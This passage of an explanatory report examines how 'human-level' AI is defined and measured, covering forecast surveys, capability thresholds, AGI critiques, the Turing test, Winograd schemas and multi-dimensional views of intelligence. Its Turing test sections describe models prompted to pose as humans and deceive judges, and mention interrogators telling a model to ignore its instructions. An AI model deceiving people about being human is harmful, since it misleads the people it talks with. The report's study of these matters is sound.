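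A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. In 2016, the median respondent asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing said in 40 years. Those asked how likely it was within 40 years said only 30%. In 2023, the same change in the question moved the 50% date from 17 years away to 34.

The forecasts still have some value. Respondents clearly expected machines to replace truck drivers before surgeons, and surgeons before AI researchers. But the forecast date for "human level" moves by decades when the question changes from tasks to jobs, so a government can't learn much from it about when to act.

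Comparing surveys adds to the confusion because they define HLMI differently. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median date of 2040–2050, but its definition covers only *most* jobs and sets no condition on cost. Grace and colleagues deliberately made the definition more demanding. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, reports the gap in the 2023 survey while quoting Müller and Bostrom's wording for HLMI. That wording makes the gap look less strange, because machines could handle most professions long before they could handle all of them.

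The forecast date for "human level" AI can depend heavily on whether the last few tasks are included. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018, who were asked what share of paid human tasks machines could do. The median respondent thought 21.5% was already feasible. The median forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. On these figures, the nine percentage points after 90% would take as long as the previous 68.5. Two forecasters who agreed on these figures would therefore give dates 25 years apart if one defined "human level" as 90% of tasks and the other as 99%.

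### How wide the human range is

Even for a single task, someone has to decide which human the machine should match. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares three companies' definitions of AGI. Microsoft's refers to matching people at all tasks, Google's to being at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's to outperforming people at most economically valuable work. None of these definitions specifies whether the comparison is with the best person at a task, an average one or one picked at random.

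This would matter little if people were all nearly alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that they are, at least compared with the full range of possible minds. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* describes his view that the step from a mouse to a chimpanzee is vastly larger than the step from an ordinary person to Einstein by most measures, such as the number of neurons or the amount of evolution required, though people tend to imagine the two as about equal. So AI might take decades to reach the level of an ordinary person and then pass Einstein almost immediately. On this view, human level is close to a single point, and a society that waited to see AI reach it would get almost no warning before something much stronger appeared.

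In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), Grace found that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players before they passed the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Backgammon programs took about two decades. AI Impacts later put the figure for chess at 49 years, from a beginner-level program in 1957 to one rated above every human in 2006. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall.

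AI also took decades to cross the human range in other games. It took more than 30 years in Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), and about 38 in draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). The early dates are uncertain because AI Impacts could find no source for the 1957 chess rating beyond a graph in a book, and its history of draughts relies mostly on Wikipedia. Even with an error of ten years, the crossings would still have taken decades rather than days.

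Image recognition is a partial exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person at sorting photographs into categories, but only three more years to match a trained one.

Slate Star Codex considered several ways to reconcile Yudkowsky's argument with Grace's data. One possibility is that human brains are so badly suited to chess that a poor player uses very little of the brain's power, leaving a wide gap between poor and good players. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving uses abilities that evolution did give us, such as recognising objects and coordinating movement, and self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck for years between bad drivers and good ones. Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at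 others, so their overall performance falls within the human range. For example, a self-driving car may have perfect reflexes and still misjudge an animal in the road.

This last explanation fits Grace's argument about uneven skills. A program could spend decades at "human level" in chess without ever resembling a human player, because its deep search compensated for its poor judgement of positions. Slate Star Codex still found it odd that the strengths and weaknesses should so often cancel out within the human range. It also considered the possibility that Yudkowsky is wrong about the range and people differ enormously. Grace has suggested that harmful mutations could cause large differences between people, just as breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse even if the machine was hard to improve.

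Grace did not claim that general AI must be equally slow. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 rating points each time their hardware doubled, but she very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain might add 300. The human range in chess covers about 2,080 points. At 30 to 60 points per doubling, a program would need roughly 35 to 70 doublings to cross that range through better hardware alone. At 300 points, it would need about seven, and a rich company could buy several doublings at once. So the history of board games is good evidence against the idea that machines *always* cross the human range quickly, but we can't infer much from it about systems that improve faster with more computing power.

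AI progress on a recent test looks more like the rapid crossing Yudkowsky described. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles released in 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Human test-takers averaged 60%, while the best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026.

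However, ARC-AGI-2 includes only puzzles that at least two people had solved, so a group of people could score 100%. In February 2026, AI was therefore above human level if that means the average test-taker's score, but below it if that means a group's combined score. The puzzles were also chosen to be easy for people and hard for the AI of the time, which helps explain AI's low starting score. The rapid rise shows that an AI's failure on a test may be a poor guide to how AI will do a year later, but not that AI has crossed the human range in reasoning generally.

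### Thresholds for particular abilities

A regulator who wants warning of a particular danger can ask which abilities the danger requires and watch for those. An AI that can't cook, feel sad or understand a joke may still be able to break into a power station's computers. The lack of an ability is reassuring only if the harm depends on that ability. Speeding up AI research, replacing office workers and overpowering human opponents all require different abilities, and none obviously requires every ability humans have.

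Even a list of required abilities can mislead, because machines may get the same result in a different way. A chess program that judges positions less well than a grandmaster could still beat him by searching further ahead. An AI system doing research might have poor taste in ideas but succeed by trying thousands of them. It is therefore safer to define a threshold by what a system can accomplish than by the skills a person would use to do it.

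Developers now apply such *capability thresholds* to their own models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI must put adequate safeguards in place before releasing a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, because it could do harm before release.

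In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. AISI's tests used simulated networks that nobody was defending, so they could not show whether a model had reached this level.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it limited access to Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It did not first have to decide whether Astra was AGI, which people disagreed about. The Critical threshold would have been useless if OpenAI had waited for that disagreement to end before restricting the model.

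Anthropic's policy separates two levels of danger from chemical and biological weapons. Roughly, a model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapons. CB-2 concerns help with novel weapons that could do far greater damage. In September 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5.5 at CB-1 but not CB-2. The same model can therefore require one set of precautions and not another, which a single label such as "human-level" could not express.

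These thresholds still refer to people. Testing for CB-1 requires an estimate of what a person with basic training could do with and without the model's help. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial made this kind of comparison with beginners. But such comparisons measure how the model changes the risk, which does not require the model to equal the people being tested.

The thresholds are harder to apply than they sound. A developer can rarely test the outcome directly, since it can't let a model attack real power stations or help a volunteer make a weapon. It has to infer the danger from simulations and substitute tasks, and experts may disagree about the inference. The companies also write their own definitions, run many of their own tests and can change the rules. A threshold for a specific ability can miss harms that nobody anticipated. These are good reasons for outside testing and for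 rules that a company can't change alone, but returning to "human level" would give regulators an even less certain measurement.

### AGI as a goal for research

Some critics want the AI field to stop aiming at general human-level intelligence. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that the goal is too vague to guide good research and that its vagueness hides disagreements about values. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

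- *Illusion of consensus*: people use the same word and assume they share a goal.
- *Supercharging bad science*: vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute.
- *Presuming value-neutrality*: researchers treat a choice about what society should want as a purely technical one.
- *Goal lottery*: money, luck or fashion determines which goals the field pursues.
- *Generality debt*: developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
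- *Normalised exclusion*: some communities and disciplines have no say in the goals.

The 2016 survey offers some evidence that a shared term can conceal large differences. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia collectively expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Yet more than half of all respondents guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher about the date. This false sense of agreement concerned the timing of HLMI rather than its meaning, so the evidence is indirect.

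OpenAI's definition illustrates the goal lottery. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that "economically valuable work" judges what is worth building by what sells. Caring for a relative at home may be worth a great deal to a society even though nobody is paid for it. They are also wary of benchmarks that claim to measure progress towards AGI, particularly the ARC tests. Publicity around these tests can encourage companies to pursue the highest score whether or not it improves the systems people use.

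They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue several worthwhile goals by several methods, and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing those goals. For instance, a researcher might aim to detect a particular cancer earlier, and then ask doctors and patients whether the system helped.

A defender of AGI could reply that people who set specific goals have often failed to anticipate what general methods can do. The AI100 panel, for instance, did not foresee general language models, which might have been developed later if the field had funded only narrow projects. This is a reasonable argument for continuing to study generality, but it doesn't require an endpoint at human level. Researchers can test whether a method carries over to new tasks without agreeing on what AGI is.

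The argument against AGI as a goal is also separate from the argument for capability thresholds. OpenAI uses thresholds while trying to build AGI, and a critic who thinks AGI is a bad goal might think those thresholds are too lenient.

### What the term is still good for

"Human-level AI" is a convenient shorthand because most people have some idea of what it means, and a politician or journalist can't define a dozen separate abilities every time the subject comes up. The term works well enough for a general warning that machines may eventually compete with people in most kinds of work. But the surveys suggest it is too vague for forecasting dates, because even specialists end up answering quite different questions.

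The better reason to keep the idea of "human level" is that an employer deciding whether to replace a worker compares a machine with a person, including what each costs. If machines could do all human work more cheaply, people would lose the protection they get from the tasks machines can't do. A threshold for cyber capabilities or a score on a set of puzzles wouldn't show whether machines had reached that point. Human-level AI that costs no more than a human worker is therefore a sensible concept for economists, even if it is a poor warning sign for other dangers.

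Human level works better as a proportion than as a single event. Fletcher and Khan describe a test proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann would say that transformative AI had arrived once AI could pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by the money they involve. Like Karnofsky's jobs condition, this doesn't require machines to do everything. People can also track the share of jobs as it rises through 10% or 30%, when many workers might already need help.

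AGI has had at least one precise practical use, as a term in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Fletcher and Khan report that leaked documents linked the declaration of AGI to $100 billion in profits, and that a later arrangement required independent experts to verify it. They note that such a clause gives both companies a financial interest in when someone declares AGI, even if the technology hasn't changed.

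OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft no longer appears to depend on AGI. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, quoted by Willison, the companies said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. But on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms. Its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

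OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was gone. Under the new terms, the payments and the licence end on fixed dates, whether or not anyone considers OpenAI's models to be AGI by then.

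## The Turing test and the objection to testing for likeness to humans

*Human-level* describes how well a machine performs, while *human-like* describes how closely its behaviour resembles a person's. A machine can have either quality without the other. The best-known test in AI, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, tests whether a machine is human-like. Critics have long argued that this is the wrong thing to test for. If they are right, a machine could change the world without passing Turing's test, and one that passed might change very little.

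### The imitation game

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to answer, so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is the person. The machine tries to pass as human, while the person tries to help the interrogator. The interrogator can ask about anything, from poetry to chess.

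Turing adapted the test from a party game in which a man pretends to be a woman, and he asked whether interrogators would be wrong as often when a machine took the man's part. Scholars still dispute the details, but most would say that a machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell it from the person. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate forecast, not the standard for passing.

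Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called the objection very strong, but answered that nobody need worry about it if a machine could play the imitation game well. Passing the test might therefore be evidence of intelligence, but failing it might show only that the machine is unlike us. A machine that did long sums instantly would be easy to identify, so Turing expected a machine built for the game to make mistakes on purpose. In one of his examples, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

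### Four objections

Many critics of the Turing test object most to the fact that it rewards deception. A machine can do better in the test by getting sums wrong on purpose, even though this does not improve its arithmetic. A program can also do well by exploiting the weaknesses of its judges.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and convinced a third of the judges at a London contest that it was human. The organisers announced that it had passed, using a 30% pass mark taken from Turing's forecast. The character gave the program an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. When someone asked how many legs a millipede has, it replied, "Just two, but Chernobyl mutants may have them up to five," according to MIT Technology Review. Leora Morgenstern, an AI researcher, told the magazine that contests like this were not valid tests, because Turing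 had meant the player to answer the questions. Stricter rules would deal with her complaint, but the machine would still have to pretend to be human, and few of the things people want from AI require that.

The result also depends on who the judges are and how long they have. *Who are you?* describes a version with only one hidden player, in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. They identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games, but in only 60% of the games against a model. Two minutes is barely enough for a greeting and a few questions, and people who had studied how language models go wrong might have done much better. Turing did not specify whether the judges should be experts or what they should know about the players, so saying that a machine has "passed the Turing test" means little without those details.

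Another complaint is that a pass-or-fail result hides gradual progress, because a program can improve from hopeless to almost convincing and still fail. *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016) lists this among the test's drawbacks, along with its narrow focus on language and its reliance on subjective judgement. Organisers could instead report the share of judges a machine fools, but that share may not rise steadily with the machine's abilities. It might even fall if the machine came to know more than any person could.

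The broadest objection is that a machine can be useful without being like us. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who attacked the Turing test in the 1990s, thought that AI researchers who aimed at imitation were making a mistake similar to one in the history of flight. Many early inventors tried to fly by copying the flapping wings of birds, and they failed. The Wright brothers succeeded by studying lift and control, and their aeroplane looked little like a bird. An aeroplane can't land on a branch, but it can carry hundreds of people across an ocean. If engineers had measured success by resemblance to birds, they would have rejected the better design.

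The comparison with flight is convincing about usefulness but less so about intelligence. The airport scheduling software that the One Hundred Year Study panel described is useful even though it does not schedule flights as a person would. But while anyone can see whether a machine is flying without comparing it to a bird, there is no equally simple way to tell whether a machine is intelligent. This is partly why François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defends a human frame of reference.

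### What researchers proposed instead

Goostman's supposed victory embarrassed many researchers. According to Nautilus, about 50 computer scientists, roboticists, linguists, psychologists and neuroscientists met in Austin, Texas, early in 2015, and many of them wanted to replace the Turing test with a series of new ones. The discussion continued in a special issue of AI Magazine in April 2016, which Marcus, Rossi and Veloso introduced in *Beyond the Turing Test*.

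Some proposals used tests that people already take. Oren Etzioni, whose survey on superintelligence appeared later that year, wrote with Peter Clark about giving machines standardised school exams. Other proposals tried to test abilities that Turing's game had left out. Scientific American describes a comprehension challenge, to test whether machines understood images, videos and audio as well as text, and a construction challenge, to test perception and physical action.

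The I-athlon went furthest towards replacing a single test with many. Adams and colleagues modelled it on the decathlon, in which athletes compete in ten events. They wanted a test to reward rational behaviour rather than humanlike behaviour, cover several dimensions of intelligence, and show incremental progress. They also wanted it to be as automated and objectively scored as possible. A machine could then improve in one event while failing another, and it would not have to convince anyone that it was human. The organisers would still have to choose the events, and a different choice could produce a different winner.

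The Winograd Schema Challenge was narrower and much further developed. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had proposed it in 2011 as a test of whether a program understands ordinary sentences. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." The program has to identify what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "large" is replaced with "small".

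A *Winograd schema* is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two that changes what a pronoun refers to. This design rules out many shortcuts. A program that always chose the nearest noun would get one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong. Since the test uses one sentence from each pair at random, the program would score 50% on average. People find the sentences so easy that they may not notice the ambiguity. Levesque and his collaborators thought that a program would need common sense to do as well as people, such as knowing that a big object won't fit into a small container.

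The Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in New York in July 2016. Under the *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules*, a team could win $25,000 by scoring 90% in each of two rounds. The first round used 60 ambiguous pronouns, mostly taken from existing writing, and only the second used Winograd schemas. The 90% mark was realistic for people. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016* (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, 2016), 21 volunteers gave the intended answer 91% of the time on a larger collection of questions, from which the organisers then chose the most reliable.

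Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, report that the best of six entries answered 29 of the 60 questions correctly, or 48%. Unexpected punctuation in the input files had affected one team's programs, and two of them scored 58% once the organisers corrected the files. People usually quote the 58%, often as a score on Winograd schemas, but no entrant attempted the schemas because none qualified for the second round.

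AI systems soon solved most of the schemas. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance score on the original collection, 57.1%, to 2018. According to Kocijan and colleagues, a language model reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another reached 90.1% that November, a little over three years after the contest.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the contest's organisers, concluded that this success did not show common sense. Other researchers had found that simple word associations were enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. A program can answer correctly without understanding storms, because people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. The models did significantly worse when another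 group corrected for such clues, for lenient scoring and for answers that the models might have picked up in training.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would attract clever engineers, who would find tricks for one narrow type of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Ed Hovy, another researcher, had predicted that a smart graduate student could probably beat it. A graduate student, Vid Kocijan, did build the first program that did much better than chance.

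The Winograd challenge required no deception or human judges, and its score could show gradual progress. It still misled its designers, so imitation can't be the Turing test's only problem. Any single task is a risky substitute for general ability, because a machine may find a way to do only that task. Hofstadter's warning also looks a little less complete in hindsight. The language models that beat the challenge were early members of a family that later did many other things, which a mere trick for pronouns would not have made possible.

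### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Language models also revived interest in Turing's original game. Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the fullest recent version, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, which first circulated as a preprint in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human player.

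The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one connected to another participant and the other to an AI system, and had up to five minutes to question both. The AI systems waited briefly before each reply, for a time that depended on the length of the messages. At the end, the interrogator chose which of the two was human, gave a reason and rated their confidence. The typical game lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages.

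Jones and Bergen gave every language model a *prompt*, a set of written instructions, telling it to convince the interrogator that it was human. The prompt also supplied background that a participant might know, such as recent news. They told some models to adopt the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. The prompt with this persona had worked best of the five they tried in an earlier study. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows fixed rules and has no knowledge of the world.

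| System | Judged human by students' choice | Judged human by Prolific participants' choice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A rate of 50% means that interrogators did no better than chance. Both models with the persona passed by this standard, and interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than the real people it competed against. LLaMa's pass among the students is less secure because it won 49 of 108 games, and a larger study might have found that students could tell it from a person slightly more often than not.

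To check whether five minutes was too short, Jones and Bergen ran another study with 15-minute games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. In 396 games with 205 participants, interrogators chose GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Tripling the time did not enable interrogators to identify the language models, although an hour might have.

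Interrogators identified ELIZA as the machine in more than three-quarters of the short games. They could therefore detect a weak machine, which makes it hard to blame the results on carelessness. But ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona, even though GPT-4o was vastly more capable. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be AI. The share of people a machine fools is therefore a poor measure of its abilities, and reporting that share would not answer the complaint about gradual progress.

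The interrogators mostly didn't test the abilities Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games, and in half they asked about subjects such as opinions, feelings and humour. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. One of the more reliable reasons for choosing a player as the human was that it did *not* know something. In 1950 a machine that could discuss chess and do arithmetic might have seemed human, but people now expect machines to do these things well and look for other signs. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game is best understood as a test of humanlikeness, in which intelligence alone is no longer enough to succeed.

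Even that needs some qualification. GPT-4.5's 73% shows that it matched interrogators' expectations of a person better than most real people did, not that it was more human than they were. In one sense the interrogators could tell it apart from people quite well, since reversing every verdict would have made them right 73% of the time. The human players, unlike GPT-4.5, were also not told to act like a slang-using introvert, and might have done better if they had been.

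Critics can reasonably point out that the models did not pass reliably without the persona. Jones and Bergen reply that all software needs instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into a model permanently. This seems right if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person. The persona matters more to whether the machine understands people, because the models needed instructions on how to seem human even when they were told they were in a Turing test.

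The experiment does show that AI can take a stranger's place in a short written conversation without being noticed. That is enough to matter for fraud, online dating and customer service, whatever it implies about intelligence. Knowing more about language models or using them often did not make people significantly better at spotting them. Interrogators who typed nonsense or told the model to ignore its instructions were right most often, but few people would do either in an ordinary conversation with a stranger.

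*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder and predicted that judges would do better than chance. In 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, so the model passed. But with so few games, judges who could spot the model 60% of the time might easily have produced the same result. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) put 17 people and 19 language models into group discussions where everyone was both player and judge, and models still sometimes passed for human.

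Speech has been harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges listening to spoken dialogues classified about 73% of them correctly. Nine AI models were worse judges, averaging 45%, with the best reaching 63%. Success in a written chat therefore does not mean that a machine could pass for a person on the telephone or in person.

### The Turing trap

If a machine can take a person's place in a conversation, an employer can use it to replace that person at work. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that this is a reason not to focus on human likeness. Brynjolfsson, the economist who made the productivity bet with Robert Gordon, accepts that humanlike AI could bring great wealth and help us understand our own minds, but he worries about who would control the wealth.

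The argument depends on whether a machine replaces what workers can do or extends it. A worker with a bulldozer can move far more earth than one with a shovel, so employers will pay that worker more, and the worker can insist on a share of the gains. When a machine can do everything the worker does, the worker has nothing left to bargain with, and the gains go mostly to the machine's owners. A government could tax the owners and share out the money, but economic power tends to bring political power. The trap is that if the payments stopped, people whose work nobody needed would be badly placed to object and so would be stuck.

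Brynjolfsson also thinks that replacement creates less value in the long run. He imagines that the craftsman Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but still no vaccines or aeroplanes. Most of the gains in living standards since then have come from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones.

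Yet he thinks three groups have too much incentive to replace people:

- *Researchers* find it hard to think of challenges that are new, useful and achievable, and if they copy a human ability they already know that the task is possible.
- *Managers* find it simpler to swap a machine for a worker than to redesign the business around what the machine does well.
- *Governments* often tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

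He would change these incentives, for instance through the tax system, and would not slow the technology down.

The distinction between replacing and extending workers is clearer in theory than in practice, as Brynjolfsson admits in a note. A program that lets one translator do the work of three extends that translator's abilities, but the other two may lose their jobs. Whether they do depends on how much more translation people buy when it gets cheaper. Jet engines made each pilot far more productive, and airlines hired more pilots because many more people wanted to fly.

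Human likeness is also probably not the real problem. Automatic telephone exchanges replaced human operators without resembling them, and OpenAI's definition of AGI makes outperforming workers the goal without mentioning likeness. Researchers could therefore give up the Turing test and still fall into the trap Brynjolfsson describes. He and his colleagues later found in payroll records that young people's employment had fallen, mainly where people used AI to do tasks for them. If AI caused the fall, this fits his concern about replacement.

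### Where likeness is useful

Some likeness to humans may be an advantage for AI systems that have to work closely with people. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that people cooperate by guessing what others are thinking and what they will do next. If a machine reasons in a familiar way, its human partner can understand and predict it with less effort. Likeness is also essential when researchers use AI to simulate people, for example to try out a survey before paying real participants.

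Likeness to humans also matters for questions that have no correct answer independent of people, such as whether a joke is funny or a remark is supportive. A machine that assesses such things has to be judged against human reactions. But Ying and colleagues accept that copying human errors could be a disadvantage in proving theorems or predicting protein structures.

They found that existing tests often measure likeness to humans badly. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on subjects such as humour, morality and social situations, and put them to 117 people. On average, people agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. For questions about recognising supportive remarks, the figure was 45%, lower than the 50% expected from guessing. One benchmark classed the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave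 it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness, so a machine that answered as most people do would have lost marks.

Ying and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare machines with actual people, including how widely people disagree, how uncertain they are and what mistakes they make. A machine that always gave the majority's answer would not be very humanlike if a third of people disagreed. Poggio and Meyers (2016) had gone further in *Turing++ Questions*, their paper in the special issue, by asking for models that match human physiology as well as human behaviour. Their goal was to understand the human mind and brain, so they couldn't ignore likeness to humans as an engineer might.

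The case for likeness to humans is weaker where people only need to predict what a machine will do. People can predict what a lift or a pocket calculator will do even though it doesn't think as they do. A machine that talks like a person might mislead its users, who could assume that it also has a person's common sense and will fail only where a person would. A better test for a machine that works with people would measure whether they can anticipate its actions and notice its mistakes. They could take this test knowing that their partner was a machine.

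## Intelligence as a matter of degree on several dimensions

AI100's *Defining AI*, part of the 2016 report, offers an alternative to measuring machines by their likeness to humans. It uses a definition that doesn't mention people, taken from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who defined intelligence as the quality that enables something "to function appropriately and with foresight in its environment".

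The panel argued that intelligence lies on a "multi-dimensional spectrum". In its view, a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, degree of autonomy and generality, but not in kind. It placed animal brains, speech recognition software, cruise control, Go programs and thermostats on the same spectrum.

### From a thermostat to a person

The panel named its four dimensions without defining them. Suppose that scale means how much information a thing handles, autonomy means how long it can work without human help, and generality means how many kinds of task it can do. Four of the panel's examples might then compare roughly like this:

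| | Scale | Speed | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Compares one temperature with one setting | Reacts within seconds or minutes | Runs for years once someone has set it | One task |
| Calculator | Handles a few numbers at a time | Far faster than a person at arithmetic | Does nothing until someone presses a key | Any problem in basic arithmetic |
| Go program | Considers thousands of positions | Can choose a move in seconds | Plays a whole game without help | One game |
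| Person | Draws on a lifetime of knowledge | Slow at arithmetic, quick at recognising a face | Chooses goals and pursues them for years | Very many tasks, including unfamiliar ones |

The thermostat is the most autonomous of the three machines but handles the least information, a contrast that a label such as "narrow AI" would not show.

The comparison also shows some gaps in the panel's list. Speed means little without a specified task, because a calculator multiplies faster than a person but can't recognise a face at all. None of the four dimensions clearly covers how well a system does its task. A program that plays random legal moves in Go can be as fast, autonomous and general as AlphaGo while playing much worse. The panel noted that calculators almost never make mistakes, but left accuracy off the list.

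Shared dimensions also don't prove that two things are the same in kind. A rowing boat and a submarine can both be rated for speed, range and depth, but the boat scores zero for depth, and rowing it harder won't enable it to dive. A calculator likewise scores zero for learning from experience. The choice between calling that a difference of degree or of kind may be a matter of taste. It matters more to a forecaster whether improving what a machine already does will eventually give it the abilities it lacks, which can't be determined from its place on a spectrum.

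AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* reprints the passage unchanged, though that doesn't commit later panels to it. The third report, from a panel led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, came out on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Smith's *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (2026) lists the report's twelve main findings, none of which restates or rejects the spectrum view.

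The 2026 panel found that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be. This seems at odds with the 2016 panel's claim that AI improves in a "continual, incremental way" and doesn't suddenly deliver life-changing products. Both can be true, since progress can look gradual to the people making it and still surprise everyone else. But in that case, the public gets less warning than one might hope, even though intelligence comes in degrees.

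### Why several dimensions do not give a ranking

A single spectrum, like the colours from red to violet, puts everything in order, but comparing things on several dimensions usually doesn't. Without a rule for trading one dimension against another, A ranks above B only if A is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Mathematicians call this a *partial order* because it can leave many pairs unranked.

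The calculator can do more kinds of problem than the thermostat, but the thermostat is more autonomous, so neither ranks above the other. Even a person doesn't strictly rank above a calculator, because the calculator is faster at arithmetic. Most of us would still rank the person higher because we already give generality far more weight than speed.

Unranked pairs become more common with more dimensions. If ratings on different dimensions are independent and there are no ties, the chance that one of two randomly chosen things beats the other on all n dimensions is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is 12.5% for four dimensions and about 0.2% for ten. Clear rankings would be more common if abilities tended to rise together, as they do in people.

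Nobody knows how many dimensions there should be. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) recount that, among psychologists, Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities, while Guilford proposed 120 and later 150. With 150 independent dimensions, almost no system would score higher than another on all of them.

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist whose book *The Measure of All Minds* is about testing humans, animals and machines, seems comfortable with this result. In *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), he calls intelligence a conglomerate of behavioural features and sees no gold standard for it in the animal kingdom. He thinks "human-level" is also becoming harder to define, because technology strengthens some people's abilities and lets others decline, and people and machines increasingly work in mixed groups.

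He also worries less about "supersmart" robots in the short term than about "supersilly" ones, which have autonomy but too little intelligence to use it safely. One of his examples is a cleaning robot that finds a gun. Giving that robot more autonomy would raise its level on one of AI100's dimensions and make it more dangerous. So the combination of levels can matter more than any overall rank, which is a good reason to record a system's level on each ability (its *capability profile*) instead of combining the levels into one score.

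### Legg and Hutter's weights

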